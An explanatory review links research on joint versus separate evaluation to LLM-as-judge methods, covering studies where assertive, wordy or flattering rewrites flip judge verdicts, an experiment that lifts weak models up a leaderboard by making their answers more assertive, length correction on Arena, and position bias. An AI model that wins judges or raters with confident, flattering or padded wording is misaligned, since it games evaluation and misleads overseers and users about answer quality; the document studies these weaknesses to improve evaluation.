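An experiment with chocolate compared what some students chose with how happy the same options made others. Hsee and Zhang offered students at a Chinese university a choice between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate, both when choosing for themselves and when choosing for other students. Yet students who were assigned one of the tasks reported an average happiness of −0.71 with the failure and 2.41 with the success,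 on a scale from −4 to 4.

The students who chose for others expected the larger chocolate to add 2.2 points of happiness. In fact, the students who ate it enjoyed it slightly less than the others enjoyed the small one, though that difference could be chance. The choosers also underestimated the effect of the task, predicting a gap of 2.7 points when the real one was 4.5. So they erred partly by underestimating the difference in kind, which one wouldn't guess from the name "distinction bias".

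The effect is more robust in some experiments than in others. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments with 824 online participants. It reproduced the result for the poetry book, but did not consistently reproduce the finding that people who compared tasks overestimated how much worse 25 negative words would make them feel than 10, or how much better 25 positive words would. Hsee and Zhang found no difference between joint and separate evaluation when they replaced the sales figures with a professor's grades, which students already know how to read.

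### Attributes that are easy to line up

Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*, distinguish "comparable" attributes, such as price, from "enriched" ones, such as brand name. Two prices are easy to compare by subtraction. A brand name means a good deal on its own, but the difference between two brands is hard to put into words. In their experiments, people gave more weight to comparable attributes when comparing products and to enriched attributes when judging each product individually.

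In one experiment described by Hsee and colleagues, people who chose among microwave ovens favoured cheap models, such as a $139 Goldstar, while people who rated how likely they were to buy each oven favoured expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. Both groups saw all the ovens together, so asking for ratings instead of a choice was enough to change the result. Telling people the range of prices had removed the reversal for CD changers, but it did not do so for microwaves. Most people already know roughly what a microwave costs, so not knowing the price range can't have caused the reversal.

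If both accounts are right, comparison should add the most weight to attributes that people can't judge in isolation but can easily compare. The length of an AI answer is a good example. Few readers know whether 180 words is long for a given question, but readers can see at once which of two answers is longer. The soundness of advice is often hard to judge either way, except when two answers contradict each other, because a judge then knows which claim to check.

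People tend to give the more important attribute more weight when they choose between two options than when they adjust one option to match the other, a pattern called the prominence effect. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two candidates for a job as a production engineer, for which technical skill was more important than human relations. One candidate scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and the other scored 78 and 91. Most people who had to choose picked the candidate with the better technical score. Other people saw the same table with one number missing and filled it in so that the candidates were equally attractive. Their answers implied a preference for the candidate with the better human relations score.

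Fischer, Carmon and colleagues (1999), in *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, attribute the effect to the goal of the task. They hypothesize that people give the most prominent attribute more weight when trying to tell options apart than when trying to make them equal. A labeler who believes accuracy matters most might therefore give it more weight when forced to pick a winner. But in this research, the "prominent" attribute can mean either the most important one or the most noticeable one, and these may differ for AI answers.

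Hsee and colleagues deny that prominence explains the reversals between joint and separate evaluation. People see both options in choice and matching tasks alike, so comparing those tasks can't show how seeing a second option affects judgment. The CD experiment also eliminated a reversal without changing which attribute was more important.

People who choose between two options also tend to ignore whatever the options share. Houston and Sherman (1995) called this "cancellation and focus", because shared features cancel out and the choice depends on the unique ones. This is partly reasonable, since a shared feature can't make one option better than the other, but the cancelled features may be the most important ones. If two answers both give the wrong boiling time and only one adds a tip about cooling, the choice depends on the tip. A rater who sees either answer alone still has to decide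 how much the wrong time matters.

Cancellation may also help explain why good options look worse when people compare them. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes six experiments by Hsee and Leclerc in which better-than-average products lost appeal when people evaluated them together, while worse-than-average products gained it. Hsee's example is a free holiday in Paris or Hawaii. Either would please most people, but when they compare the two, they notice that Paris has no beach and Hawaii has no Eiffel Tower. Comparison changes how highly people rate both options but not which one they rank higher, so it doesn't distort a simple choice. It does affect the absolute scores given by a judge who sees both answers.

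### A small shift in weights, worked through

How far do the weights have to move before the verdict changes? Suppose answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for polish, and answer B scores 7 for accuracy and 8 for polish. A judge who gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and polish a weight of 0.2 prefers A:

$$A: 0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 5 = 7.4 \qquad B: 0.8 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 8 = 7.2$$

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the same judge prefers B:

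$$A: 0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 5 = 6.8 \qquad B: 0.6 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 8 = 7.4$$

The judge has read both answers correctly and still thinks that A is more accurate and that accuracy matters more than polish. But the verdict changes when the weight on accuracy falls below 0.75.

Salience theory, which the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer developed in the early 2010s, offers a formula for such shifts. They propose that an attribute attracts attention when an option's value on it differs a lot, in proportion, from the average of the options on view. One simple measure of the salience of a value $a$, where the average is $\bar a$, is

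$$\sigma(a, \bar a) = \frac{|a - \bar a|}{a + \bar a}$$

Because the measure is proportional, the same difference matters less between large numbers. In their example, a shopper sees one wine at $10 and another at $20, and the more expensive one is perhaps 50% better. In the shop, the shopper notices that one costs twice as much and buys the cheaper bottle. In a restaurant that charges $50 and $60 for the same wines, the $10 difference looks small, so the shopper notices the difference in quality more and orders the better wine.

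The theory then shrinks the weight of the less salient attributes. Rank the attributes for each option by salience, starting from 0 for the most salient, and let $k_i$ be the rank of attribute $i$. If $w_i$ is the weight that the judge would give the attribute on reflection, the weight that the judge actually uses is

$$\hat w_i = \frac{w_i\,\delta^{k_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,\delta^{k_j}}$$

where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. If it equals 1, salience has no effect, and smaller values mean that the judge neglects the less salient attributes more.

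In the example, the two answers average 7.5 for accuracy and 6.5 for polish. For answer A, the salience of accuracy is 0.5/15.5, or 0.03, and the salience of polish is 1.5/11.5, or 0.13. For answer B, the figures are 0.03 and 0.10. Polish is more salient than accuracy in both answers, so the judge shrinks the weight on accuracy. With $\delta$ at 0.375, the weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on polish become 0.6 and 0.4, and B wins. Any $\delta$ below 0.75 reverses the verdict.

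In the simplest version of the theory, a judge who sees A alone has no other option to average it with, so no attribute stands out and the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2. Separate evaluation is then undistorted, which is hard to reconcile with the ice cream and dinnerware examples. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer allow for this by assuming that people also compare an option with others that come to mind. The formula also suits prices better than quality scores, because a price has a true zero, while the zero on a polish scale is a convention. Starting the scale at a different number would change the salience figures without changing the answers themselves.

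The other accounts make different predictions about A and B. The prominence effect should help A if judges treat accuracy as the most important attribute. The evaluability hypothesis should also help A if judges can't assess accuracy from one answer alone and the conflict between A's and B's claims reveals the error. Comparison should help B if the difference in polish is obvious but the difference in accuracy stays hidden. We can't tell from psychology alone which of these happens with AI answers.

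When two answers differ noticeably in polish, the difference changes how much each attribute counts in the judge's preference. People sometimes call this anchoring, but that term usually means that an estimate shifts towards a number the person has just seen. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 from people who had seen 10, and 45 from people who had seen 65. Similarly, a rater who has just seen an answer score 9 might give the next one a higher score than it deserves, which can happen even with only one answer in view. Hiding earlier scores would reduce anchoring but not the effect of the difference in polish.

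### The dispute over which judgment to trust

The usual advice to decision-makers is to consider alternatives, and Hsee and colleagues agree that joint evaluation is better in most cases because it makes trade-offs explicit. They cite a study in which people recalled one decision that had turned out well and one that had turned out badly. The strongest single difference between the two decisions was whether the person had considered other courses of action. But people may also have been more likely to remember not considering alternatives when a decision had turned out badly.

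Hsee and Zhang have reservations about side-by-side comparison mainly when people will later live with only the option they chose. For example, a shopper comparing two pairs of loudspeakers might buy the ugly pair because it sounds slightly better. At home, the shopper has no other pair to compare the sound with but sees the ugly speakers every day. They therefore advise people to evaluate options the way they will later experience them. The shopper should listen to each pair in a separate room, write down an impression, and take a break in between. Hsee and Zhang recommend side-by-side comparison for choosing a party dress, because guests will compare dresses, and for university admissions, where the aim is to find the strongest applicants and nobody's enjoyment is at stake.

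Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that neither judging options alone nor comparing them is reliable. People who judge an option alone may ignore an important characteristic because they can't assess it, while people who compare options may give too much weight to an unimportant one because the contrast is so clear. Comparison provides more information, but it isn't necessarily better, because people can misuse that information. A 2018 Marginal Revolution post of the same title applies the point to Hsee's dictionaries. The one with 20,000 entries looks better beside the one with 10,000, but it may be worse for most purposes because finding a word takes longer.

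Sunstein also warns that sellers can exploit customers whether they see a product alone or beside others, in a passage quoted in another Conversable Economist post (2018). A seller whose product customers will see alone should display a strength they can recognise, such as an intact cover, and give its weaknesses in units they can't interpret. A seller who expects a comparison should offer an easy contrast on a feature that sounds important, whether or not it affects customers' lives. Training a language model on comparisons could likewise favour features that sound important, even if they don't matter, without any intent to deceive, because it rewards whatever wins the comparison.

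Sunstein argues that whether to judge options together or separately depends on the purpose of the judgment, such as consumer welfare, preventing discrimination or deterring wrongdoing. He adds that "global" evaluation, which takes in a wider range of options and characteristics, would be much better in the right circumstances but is often impractical. The CD experiment suggests that telling raters the range of an attribute is a modest substitute, because they can then judge one product almost as if they had seen the market.

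Whether separate ratings or side-by-side comparisons are better for judging AI answers depends on what is being measured. Someone who asks how long to cook an egg usually sees one answer, just as a shopper has only one pair of speakers at home. A slight advantage in wording that labelers noticed side by side may make no difference to that person, so separate ratings are the closer match for predicting how satisfied the person will be on reading the answer. Correctness matters even if the reader never sees a better answer, because a wrong cooking time spoils the egg. If a second answer helps the labeler catch that mistake, the comparison is useful even though no user will ever make it.

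## Surface features that win comparisons between AI answers

People who compare two options give more weight to differences they can easily see. LLM judges showed a similar weakness when Tripathi and colleagues rewrote losing answers to be more assertive, wordy or flattering. The rewrites reversed about 35% of comparisons, but only about 9% of verdicts based on separate scores.

### Rewriting the losing answer

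Six language models from 2023 wrote the original answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench, which cover subjects such as reasoning, mathematics and writing. OpenAI's o3-mini did the rewriting. Assertive rewrites had to sound authoritative and decisive, and sycophantic ones had to be exceptionally polite and supportive. "Prolix" rewrites had to use advanced vocabulary and intricate sentences, so they test elaborate language at least as much as length.

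o3-mini was instructed to keep every fact and figure in its rewrites, including the wrong ones. One question described people getting on and off a bus and asked how many had boarded at the terminal. The original answer was 15 instead of the correct 38, and the assertive rewrite kept the 15 but described it as "indisputable".

The judges were four open models, two small and two large. Averaged over the three kinds of rewriting, their preferences changed this often:

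| Judge | Separate scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Larger judges were about as easy to sway as smaller ones. The larger Llama produced the highest figure overall, 42.5%, when comparing assertive rewrites, and the larger Qwen produced the lowest figure for comparisons, 25.5%, on the same task.

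Tripathi and colleagues didn't include a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how often a judge's verdict changes when the wording changes but the tone doesn't. This matters because o3-mini writes much better than most of the six models whose answers it edited. The three kinds of rewriting also had almost identical effects on comparisons, between 34.9% and 35.5% when averaged over the judges. Confidence, dense vocabulary and flattery are unlikely to be equally persuasive, so part of the effect may come from something the rewrites share, such as smoother prose. The 35% figure may therefore overstate the effect of tone, but this can't explain the gap between 35% and 9%, because both formats used the same rewrites.

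The second data set tests formatting. Tripathi and colleagues adapted 400 prompts from IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, so that each had a question and three formatting rules. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three rules, then rewrote them in the same three styles. The researchers told the judges to assess only the formatting and ignore length, so the correct verdict was always a tie if the rewrites still followed the rules.

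When judges scored the two answers separately, the scores tied in 85–93% of cases, depending on the judge. When they compared the answers directly, they called a tie in only 2–7% of cases, even though the prompt offered that option, and tended to choose the rewritten answer instead. The larger judges were most susceptible to assertive rewrites, while the smaller judges often favoured wordy ones.

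However, not every pair was a true tie. One prompt asked about the weather in the Arctic and banned the words "yes" and "no". The assertive rewrite printed in the paper calls the Arctic "no place for the faint of heart", which breaks the rule. A judge that preferred this rewrite made a worse mistake than the paper's scoring reflects, and a judge that scored both versions equally was also wrong. One example can't show how often rewrites broke a prompt's instructions.

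### Are the scores robust or only coarse?

Surface features might have little effect on scores simply because the scores are already at the top of the scale. In the formatting test, the original answers followed every rule, so a judge that gives 7 out of 7 for full compliance can't add points for a confident tone. The probability-weighted averages that Tripathi and colleagues describe would seldom be exactly equal, so the very high rate of ties suggests that they counted ties in whole points.

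The MT-Bench figures could similarly hide an effect. A rewrite that raises the losing answer from 4 to 5 doesn't change the verdict if the other answer has a 6. In a direct comparison, a slight change is enough to alter the verdict if the judge was nearly indifferent.

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) gives this objection some support. It adjusted a language model to emphasise particular values and had another model judge the results. The adjusted answers won 55–65% of comparisons, but in ratings from 0 to 10, the strength of the adjustment accounted for less than 3% of the variation. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because if two equal groups of answers have normally distributed scores and one group wins 60% of random pairings, group membership accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

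A better test of the objection is to make the worse answer sound more confident. Tripathi and colleagues had GPT-4 write one answer that followed all three formatting rules and others that broke one, two or all three. When the tone was unchanged, the two larger judges usually identified the compliant answer, whether they compared answers or scored them, especially when the other answer broke several rules. With assertive versions of the rule-breaking answers, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly when the answer broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of scores hardly changed.

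If the scale had been too coarse to register a broken rule, the two answers would have tied and the scores would have failed this test, so coarseness can't be the whole explanation. But assertiveness may still have affected the scores. If the compliant answer had a 7, an assertive tone could have raised the other answer from 4 to 5 without affecting accuracy. A broken formatting rule is also a clear defect, and a seven-point scale might still miss subtler differences, such as a slightly better explanation.

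Tripathi and colleagues also tried to manipulate a leaderboard. They ranked the six MT-Bench models twice, once from comparisons and once from scores converted into wins and losses. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models climbed sharply in the ranking from comparisons but moved less in the ranking from scores. The ranking from scores was harder to manipulate, but not necessarily accurate. It had placed GPT-4 among the bottom three, although GPT-4 was the strongest of the six in most tests at the time.

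### How stronger judges handled deceptive answers

Jeong, Park and colleagues had already tested both formats on answers built to fool the judge in *The Comparative Trap* (2024). They used 319 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that looks attractive but doesn't follow it. For contrast, they used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary answers from MT-Bench. The table shows the percentage of cases where each judge agreed with the human choice.

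| Judge | Deceptive pairs, separate scores | Deceptive pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, separate scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

On the deceptive pairs, GPT-3.5 did worse than chance when it compared answers and about as well as chance when it scored them separately. Separate scoring removed its bias toward the attractive answers but didn't enable it to identify the good ones. The advantage of separate scoring shrinks from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, or six pairs out of 319. All four judge models are now old, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures.

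On ordinary pairs, comparison did better than rating with every judge, by 5 to 17 points. The coarseness of the rating scale probably contributed to this gap, because the human judges could call a tie and Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores, which tie often. They also tested 358 other ordinary pairs in which ties were impossible, using probability-weighted average scores. Comparison still did better, but GPT-4o's gap was under 4 points, compared with 17 on MT-Bench. GPT-3.5's gap stayed large, at 12 points.

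Jeong and colleagues' results suggest that stronger judges largely avoid the problem, but Tripathi and colleagues found that judges with 70 billion parameters were no harder to sway than judges with 3 billion. Differences between the answer pairs they used explain some of this disagreement. Every deceptive pair in Jeong and colleagues' study contains a flaw that a capable judge can find, whereas many of Tripathi and colleagues' pairs differed in little except style, so a judge had little else to base its choice on. This doesn't explain why Tripathi and colleagues' larger judges also favoured assertive answers that broke the rules.

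### Assessing each answer before comparing

A judge can correctly describe a flaw in an answer and still choose that answer. Jeong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 describe the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 of its explanations for wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose. It evidently gave the flaw too little weight, although a model's written explanation doesn't always reflect what determined its verdict.

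Some of the "wrong" verdicts are also debatable. One instruction asked for a witty headline about a study that found spinach increases intelligence. The judge chose "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!", as many editors would, but the human label favoured "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?"

If comparison makes a judge discount flaws it has detected, it may help to have the judge assess each answer separately first. In PREPAIR, Jeong and colleagues' version of this approach, the judge writes an analysis of each answer without access to the other. It then receives both answers and both analyses, and picks the better answer.

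In one test, GPT-3.5 compared two answers to a request for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer described a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The other listed self-driving cars, voice assistants, fraud detection and several more applications. When GPT-3.5 reasoned about both answers together, it chose the list because it was more comprehensive. When it analysed the list alone, it noted that the request was for a single example, and it then chose the vacuum cleaner.

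On the deceptive pairs, PREPAIR raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5's comparisons from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68% to 78%. GPT-4 improved from 78% to 81%, and GPT-4o got one more pair right out of 319.

To test whether the extra writing alone explained the gain, Jeong and colleagues also had the judges analyze each answer with both in view. This barely helped GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini, which reached 38% and 69%, so nearly all of their gain came from hiding the other answer. GPT-4o did equally well whether or not the other answer was hidden.

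On ordinary pairs, the method lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 by about 3 points and left that of the other two judges almost unchanged. It also needs an extra call to the judge for each answer, although a developer who compares one answer with many others can reuse the analysis of that answer. GPT-3.5 also reached 54% on the deceptive pairs when it instead wrote its own criteria for the task before comparing the answers, and combining the two methods brought it to 58%.

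### Newer judges and longer summaries

Research from 2026 on newer judges covers length more than tone. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four open models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, then compared the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which a judge reached a decision, and winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers.

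The researchers then equalised the lengths. Asking for a certain number of words hadn't been enough, since one model hit the target range on only 7% of its first drafts. So they used a program to count the words in each draft and tell the model how far off it was, and repeated this until the summary was close to a tenth of the article's length. The longer summary now won about 57% of decided pairs, and winners were only about one word longer than losers.

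The drop from 74% to 57% is not all evidence of bias, because a longer summary has room for more facts and a judge that prefers it may be right. The remaining 57% may reflect an extra detail that took a few more words. It probably doesn't reflect length as such, since hardly any reader would notice a difference of a word or so.

Zarei and colleagues used only comparisons, so their results can't show whether separate scores would have favoured longer summaries just as much. Yagubyan used both formats but didn't add surface features to the answers. Neither study repeated Tripathi and colleagues' experiment on newer judges, and the gap may not be as large as 35% against 9% for models that write out long reasoning before giving a verdict.

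### Confident wording and human raters

People are also susceptible to a confident tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers also checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

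The crowd workers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may not have raised the ratings, because better answers may also sound more assured. But in a separate set of answers, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did. If raters overlook many errors and give little weight to those they notice, a confident wrong answer can score well.

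The workers gave absolute ratings but saw two answers at a time. Hosking and colleagues chose this arrangement because earlier research had found that raters agree most when they score several answers shown together. Their results show that tone can affect raters even when they use a numerical scale, but not whether the effect would have been weaker if the workers had seen each answer alone.

### How leaderboards correct for length

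Public votes allow a much larger test, although only of comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users ask a question, see two anonymous answers and vote for one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that started the site, describes a correction for style. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the hidden scores of the two models, $z$ measures how much their answers differ in a style feature such as length, and $\gamma$ is the weight that voters give to that difference. The method estimates $\gamma$ and the models' scores together from the votes. A model that wins mainly by writing longer answers then gets a lower score, because the length term accounts for some of its wins.

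LMSYS measures the difference in length in proportion to the total:

$$z \propto \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore gives a value of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalises these values so that the weights for different features are comparable.

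The weight for length was 0.249, much larger than the weights for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If the normalised differences have a standard deviation of 1, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than its rival should win 56% of votes when the two models are equally strong. An answer with the same advantage in lists should win less than 51%. If the formula leaves out length, the weight for lists rises to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

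Correcting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. If longer answers are often better because they explain more, the correction penalises models for useful explanations as well as for padding. It also adjusts only the models' average scores and doesn't show which individual votes depended on length.

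Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which applies the same method to its own votes. On the scale both use, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes against its rival when their answers don't differ in style. The length weight of 0.249 is worth about 43 points on that scale. *RSI Arena* still uses the values Arena published in 2024 as its reference.

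The effects of style vary with the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company found that style affected votes on web search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. Arena returned the search leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry formula while it studied the difference. In May 2026 it began to count votes from chats that started with a single model and later became comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a correction for that too.

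*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies a broader version of the method to about 137,000 votes with a clear winner, covering 116 models, from Compar:IA, a French site similar to Arena. It adds language features such as readability and vocabulary variety, and finds that many of the associations between style and winning overlap. A correction for length alone may therefore also capture part of the effect of formatting or vocabulary. Bansal and colleagues' human comparisons also showed that length does not always predict the winner.

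### Human studies that vary the format

*JudgmentBench* (2026) comes closest to testing whether comparison makes people more susceptible to surface features. People assessed answers prepared at several intended levels of quality, such as "good" and "excellent", either with a rubric or by comparison. Comparisons recovered the intended order better, even though they took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for rubrics. The higher-quality answer won 66.9% of the comparisons.

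The better answers also tended to be much longer. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the win rate's lead over chance is associated with length, so the win rate would be about 56% without that portion. They note that this isn't necessarily a bias, since a better answer may need to be longer. The study also can't separate the effect of showing two answers from the effect of the rubric, which has judges check a list of criteria instead of giving one overall score.

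*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical answers, warns that fluency, formatting or a confident tone could influence which answer wins even when the judges are human experts. The study did not measure this effect, but its evaluation system, MOOVE, keeps rubric scores together with pairwise choices, so researchers can look for answers that win the comparison despite failing a clinical criterion.

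None of these human studies changed only the style of an answer and then collected both separate scores and comparisons, as Tripathi and colleagues did with LLM judges. Hosking and colleagues have published data that include cautious and authoritative answers to the same kinds of prompt, and the workers' ratings of them. A researcher could show those answers to new raters, one at a time and in pairs, and count how many factual errors the raters miss in each format.

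## The effect of which answer is shown first

People and LLM judges often favour one position over the other, even though an answer's position can't make it better or worse. A judge who rewards length or tone may at least be responding to something useful, because those are properties of the answer itself.

### The time-order error

In 1860, Gustav Fechner reported that people who compare two equal things in succession, such as two weights, tend to judge one of them as greater depending on the order. He called this the time-order error. Under Thurstone's model, equal options should each win half the time in either order, so people must be doing more than perceiving each option and picking the higher one.

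Hellström, in *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*, proposes that people blend each option with a reference level, which reflects their surroundings and recent experience, and then compare the two blends:

$$d = k\big\{[s_1\psi_1 + (1-s_1)\psi_r] - [s_2\psi_2 + (1-s_2)\psi_r]\big\}$$

Here $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are the sensations from the first and second options, $\psi_r$ is the reference level, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the weights of the two options, and $k$ sets the scale. The judge prefers the first option if $d$ is positive. The first option often has the lower weight, perhaps because the judge's memory of it has faded and the reference level replaces what was lost.

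Suppose two tunes are equally pleasant, at 7, the reference level is 5, and the weights are 0.7 for the first tune and 0.9 for the second. Blending each tune's pleasantness with the reference level gives 6.4 for the first and 6.8 for the second, so people prefer the second. If both tunes are unpleasant, at 3, the blends are 3.6 and 3.2, so people prefer the first. Hellström cites a 1967 experiment by Koh in which people preferred the second of two equally pleasant pieces of music and the first of two equally unpleasant ones.

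In Hellström's experiments, 32 students compared colour patterns and 30 people compared short jingles. The second option had more weight than the first in both experiments. Participants also chose the second option slightly more often overall, but that difference could be due to chance.

Hellström also describes a much larger effect in a survey by Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann (1995). Only 35% of students found tennis more exciting when they compared tennis with soccer, but 77% did when they compared soccer with tennis. When the same researchers asked about teachers, the group named first had the advantage. 55% of students thought male teachers were more empathic than female teachers if the question named male teachers first, compared with 12% if it named them second. Hellström can explain both results by assuming that sports are more attractive than the reference level and teachers less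 so, but the survey did not test that assumption. The wording of the question also changed which option was compared with the other, so order may not fully explain the results.

Other researchers think that much of the time-order error comes from guessing. People who can't tell two options apart still have to choose, and may habitually choose the same position. If position matters only when judges are guessing, letting them call a tie should remove most of the effect, but it should not if they weigh the first and second options differently.

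### Adding the order effect to Bradley–Terry

Davidson and Beaver (1977) modelled the effect by adding a constant $b$ to the Bradley–Terry formula, much like home advantage in sport. If A comes first,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B + b)}}$$

If A comes second, the formula subtracts $b$ instead. A positive $b$ favours the first position and a negative $b$ favours the second.

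Suppose A is better than B by 0.4 points and $b$ is 0.8. Without an order effect, A would win 60% of the time. With it, the effective gap is 1.2 when A comes first, and A wins 77% of the time. When B comes first, the effective gap is −0.4 and A wins only 40% of the time, so B usually wins despite being the worse answer.

If A is shown first in half of the comparisons, it wins 58.5% overall, and a plain Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of 0.34. Balancing the order makes the estimated gap smaller but doesn't change its sign. The sign stays the same however large $b$ is, because the better answer wins more often when shown first than the worse answer does when shown first.

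Unbalanced orders can distort the fitted gap much more than balanced ones. If A always comes first, the fitted gap is 1.2, three times the true gap of 0.4. If A always comes second, the fitted gap is −0.4, so A is wrongly ranked below B.

A constant $b$ is only an approximation. In Hellström's formula, the advantage of a position depends on how good the options are, and can switch to the other position. *Time- and Space-Order Effects in Timed Discrimination of Brightness and Size* reports that, for pairs of visual stimuli, the size and direction of the order effect varied with how large or bright the stimuli were and how far apart they were.

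### How much order affects LLM judges

Researchers usually report either position bias or the flip rate. Position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins differs from 50% when every pair is shown in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs where the winner changes when the order is swapped. If a judge's flips favour the first answer as often as the second, its position bias is zero, whatever its flip rate.

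In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, position bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. The worked example above, with a $b$ of 0.8, would give about 18 points, which is near the top of this range.

Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for flips, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest judges, flipped less often on the harder questions. The researchers had turned off built-in reasoning in several models, so those models might behave differently in normal use.

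Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of all the models tested, but it gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated a comparison.

Flip rates should also be compared with how often verdicts disagree when the same order is repeated. In the worked example, two independent verdicts in opposite orders disagree about 55% of the time, but they would disagree 48% of the time even if $b$ were zero.

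Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested LLM judges on 439 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. They compared how often verdicts changed when they swapped the order of the answers and when they repeated the same prompt. For each of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the prompt did. For the two judges from 2024, it changed 37 and 21 more.

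Position bias also occurs in typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues found it in all eight they tested, with up to 24 extra changes per 100 verdicts. Two of the eight were built on Qwen3.8-27B, one of the LLM judges whose verdicts hardly changed with order. The bias in these two could come from the extra training, the form of the question, the lack of a written explanation, or how the verdict is extracted.

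The measured effect of answer order can depend on how the judge's verdict is extracted. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which an LLM judge didn't start its reply with a verdict. Using the verdict with the highest probability as the reply's first word, the judgment flipped when the answers were swapped on 89.7% of pairs. Using the verdict in the full reply, it flipped on 47.5%. Accuracy hardly changed in most of the paper's tests, so the first-word shortcut mainly distorts measurements of position bias.

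### Why summaries give higher figures

Zarei and colleagues found much more position bias in their November 2026 study of summaries. When their four judges had to pick a winner between summaries of equalised length, they chose the same position in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs. Random variation can't explain the highest figure, which came from DeepSeek-V3.1, because that model changed only about 4% of its verdicts when the researchers repeated identical prompts.

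These judges were older than the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, and the summaries were very similar to each other. The task also seems to matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 4 points on MT-Bench in Norman and colleagues' tests. But when it compared pairs of summaries in both orders in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary was shown second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever was shown first both times for one pair.

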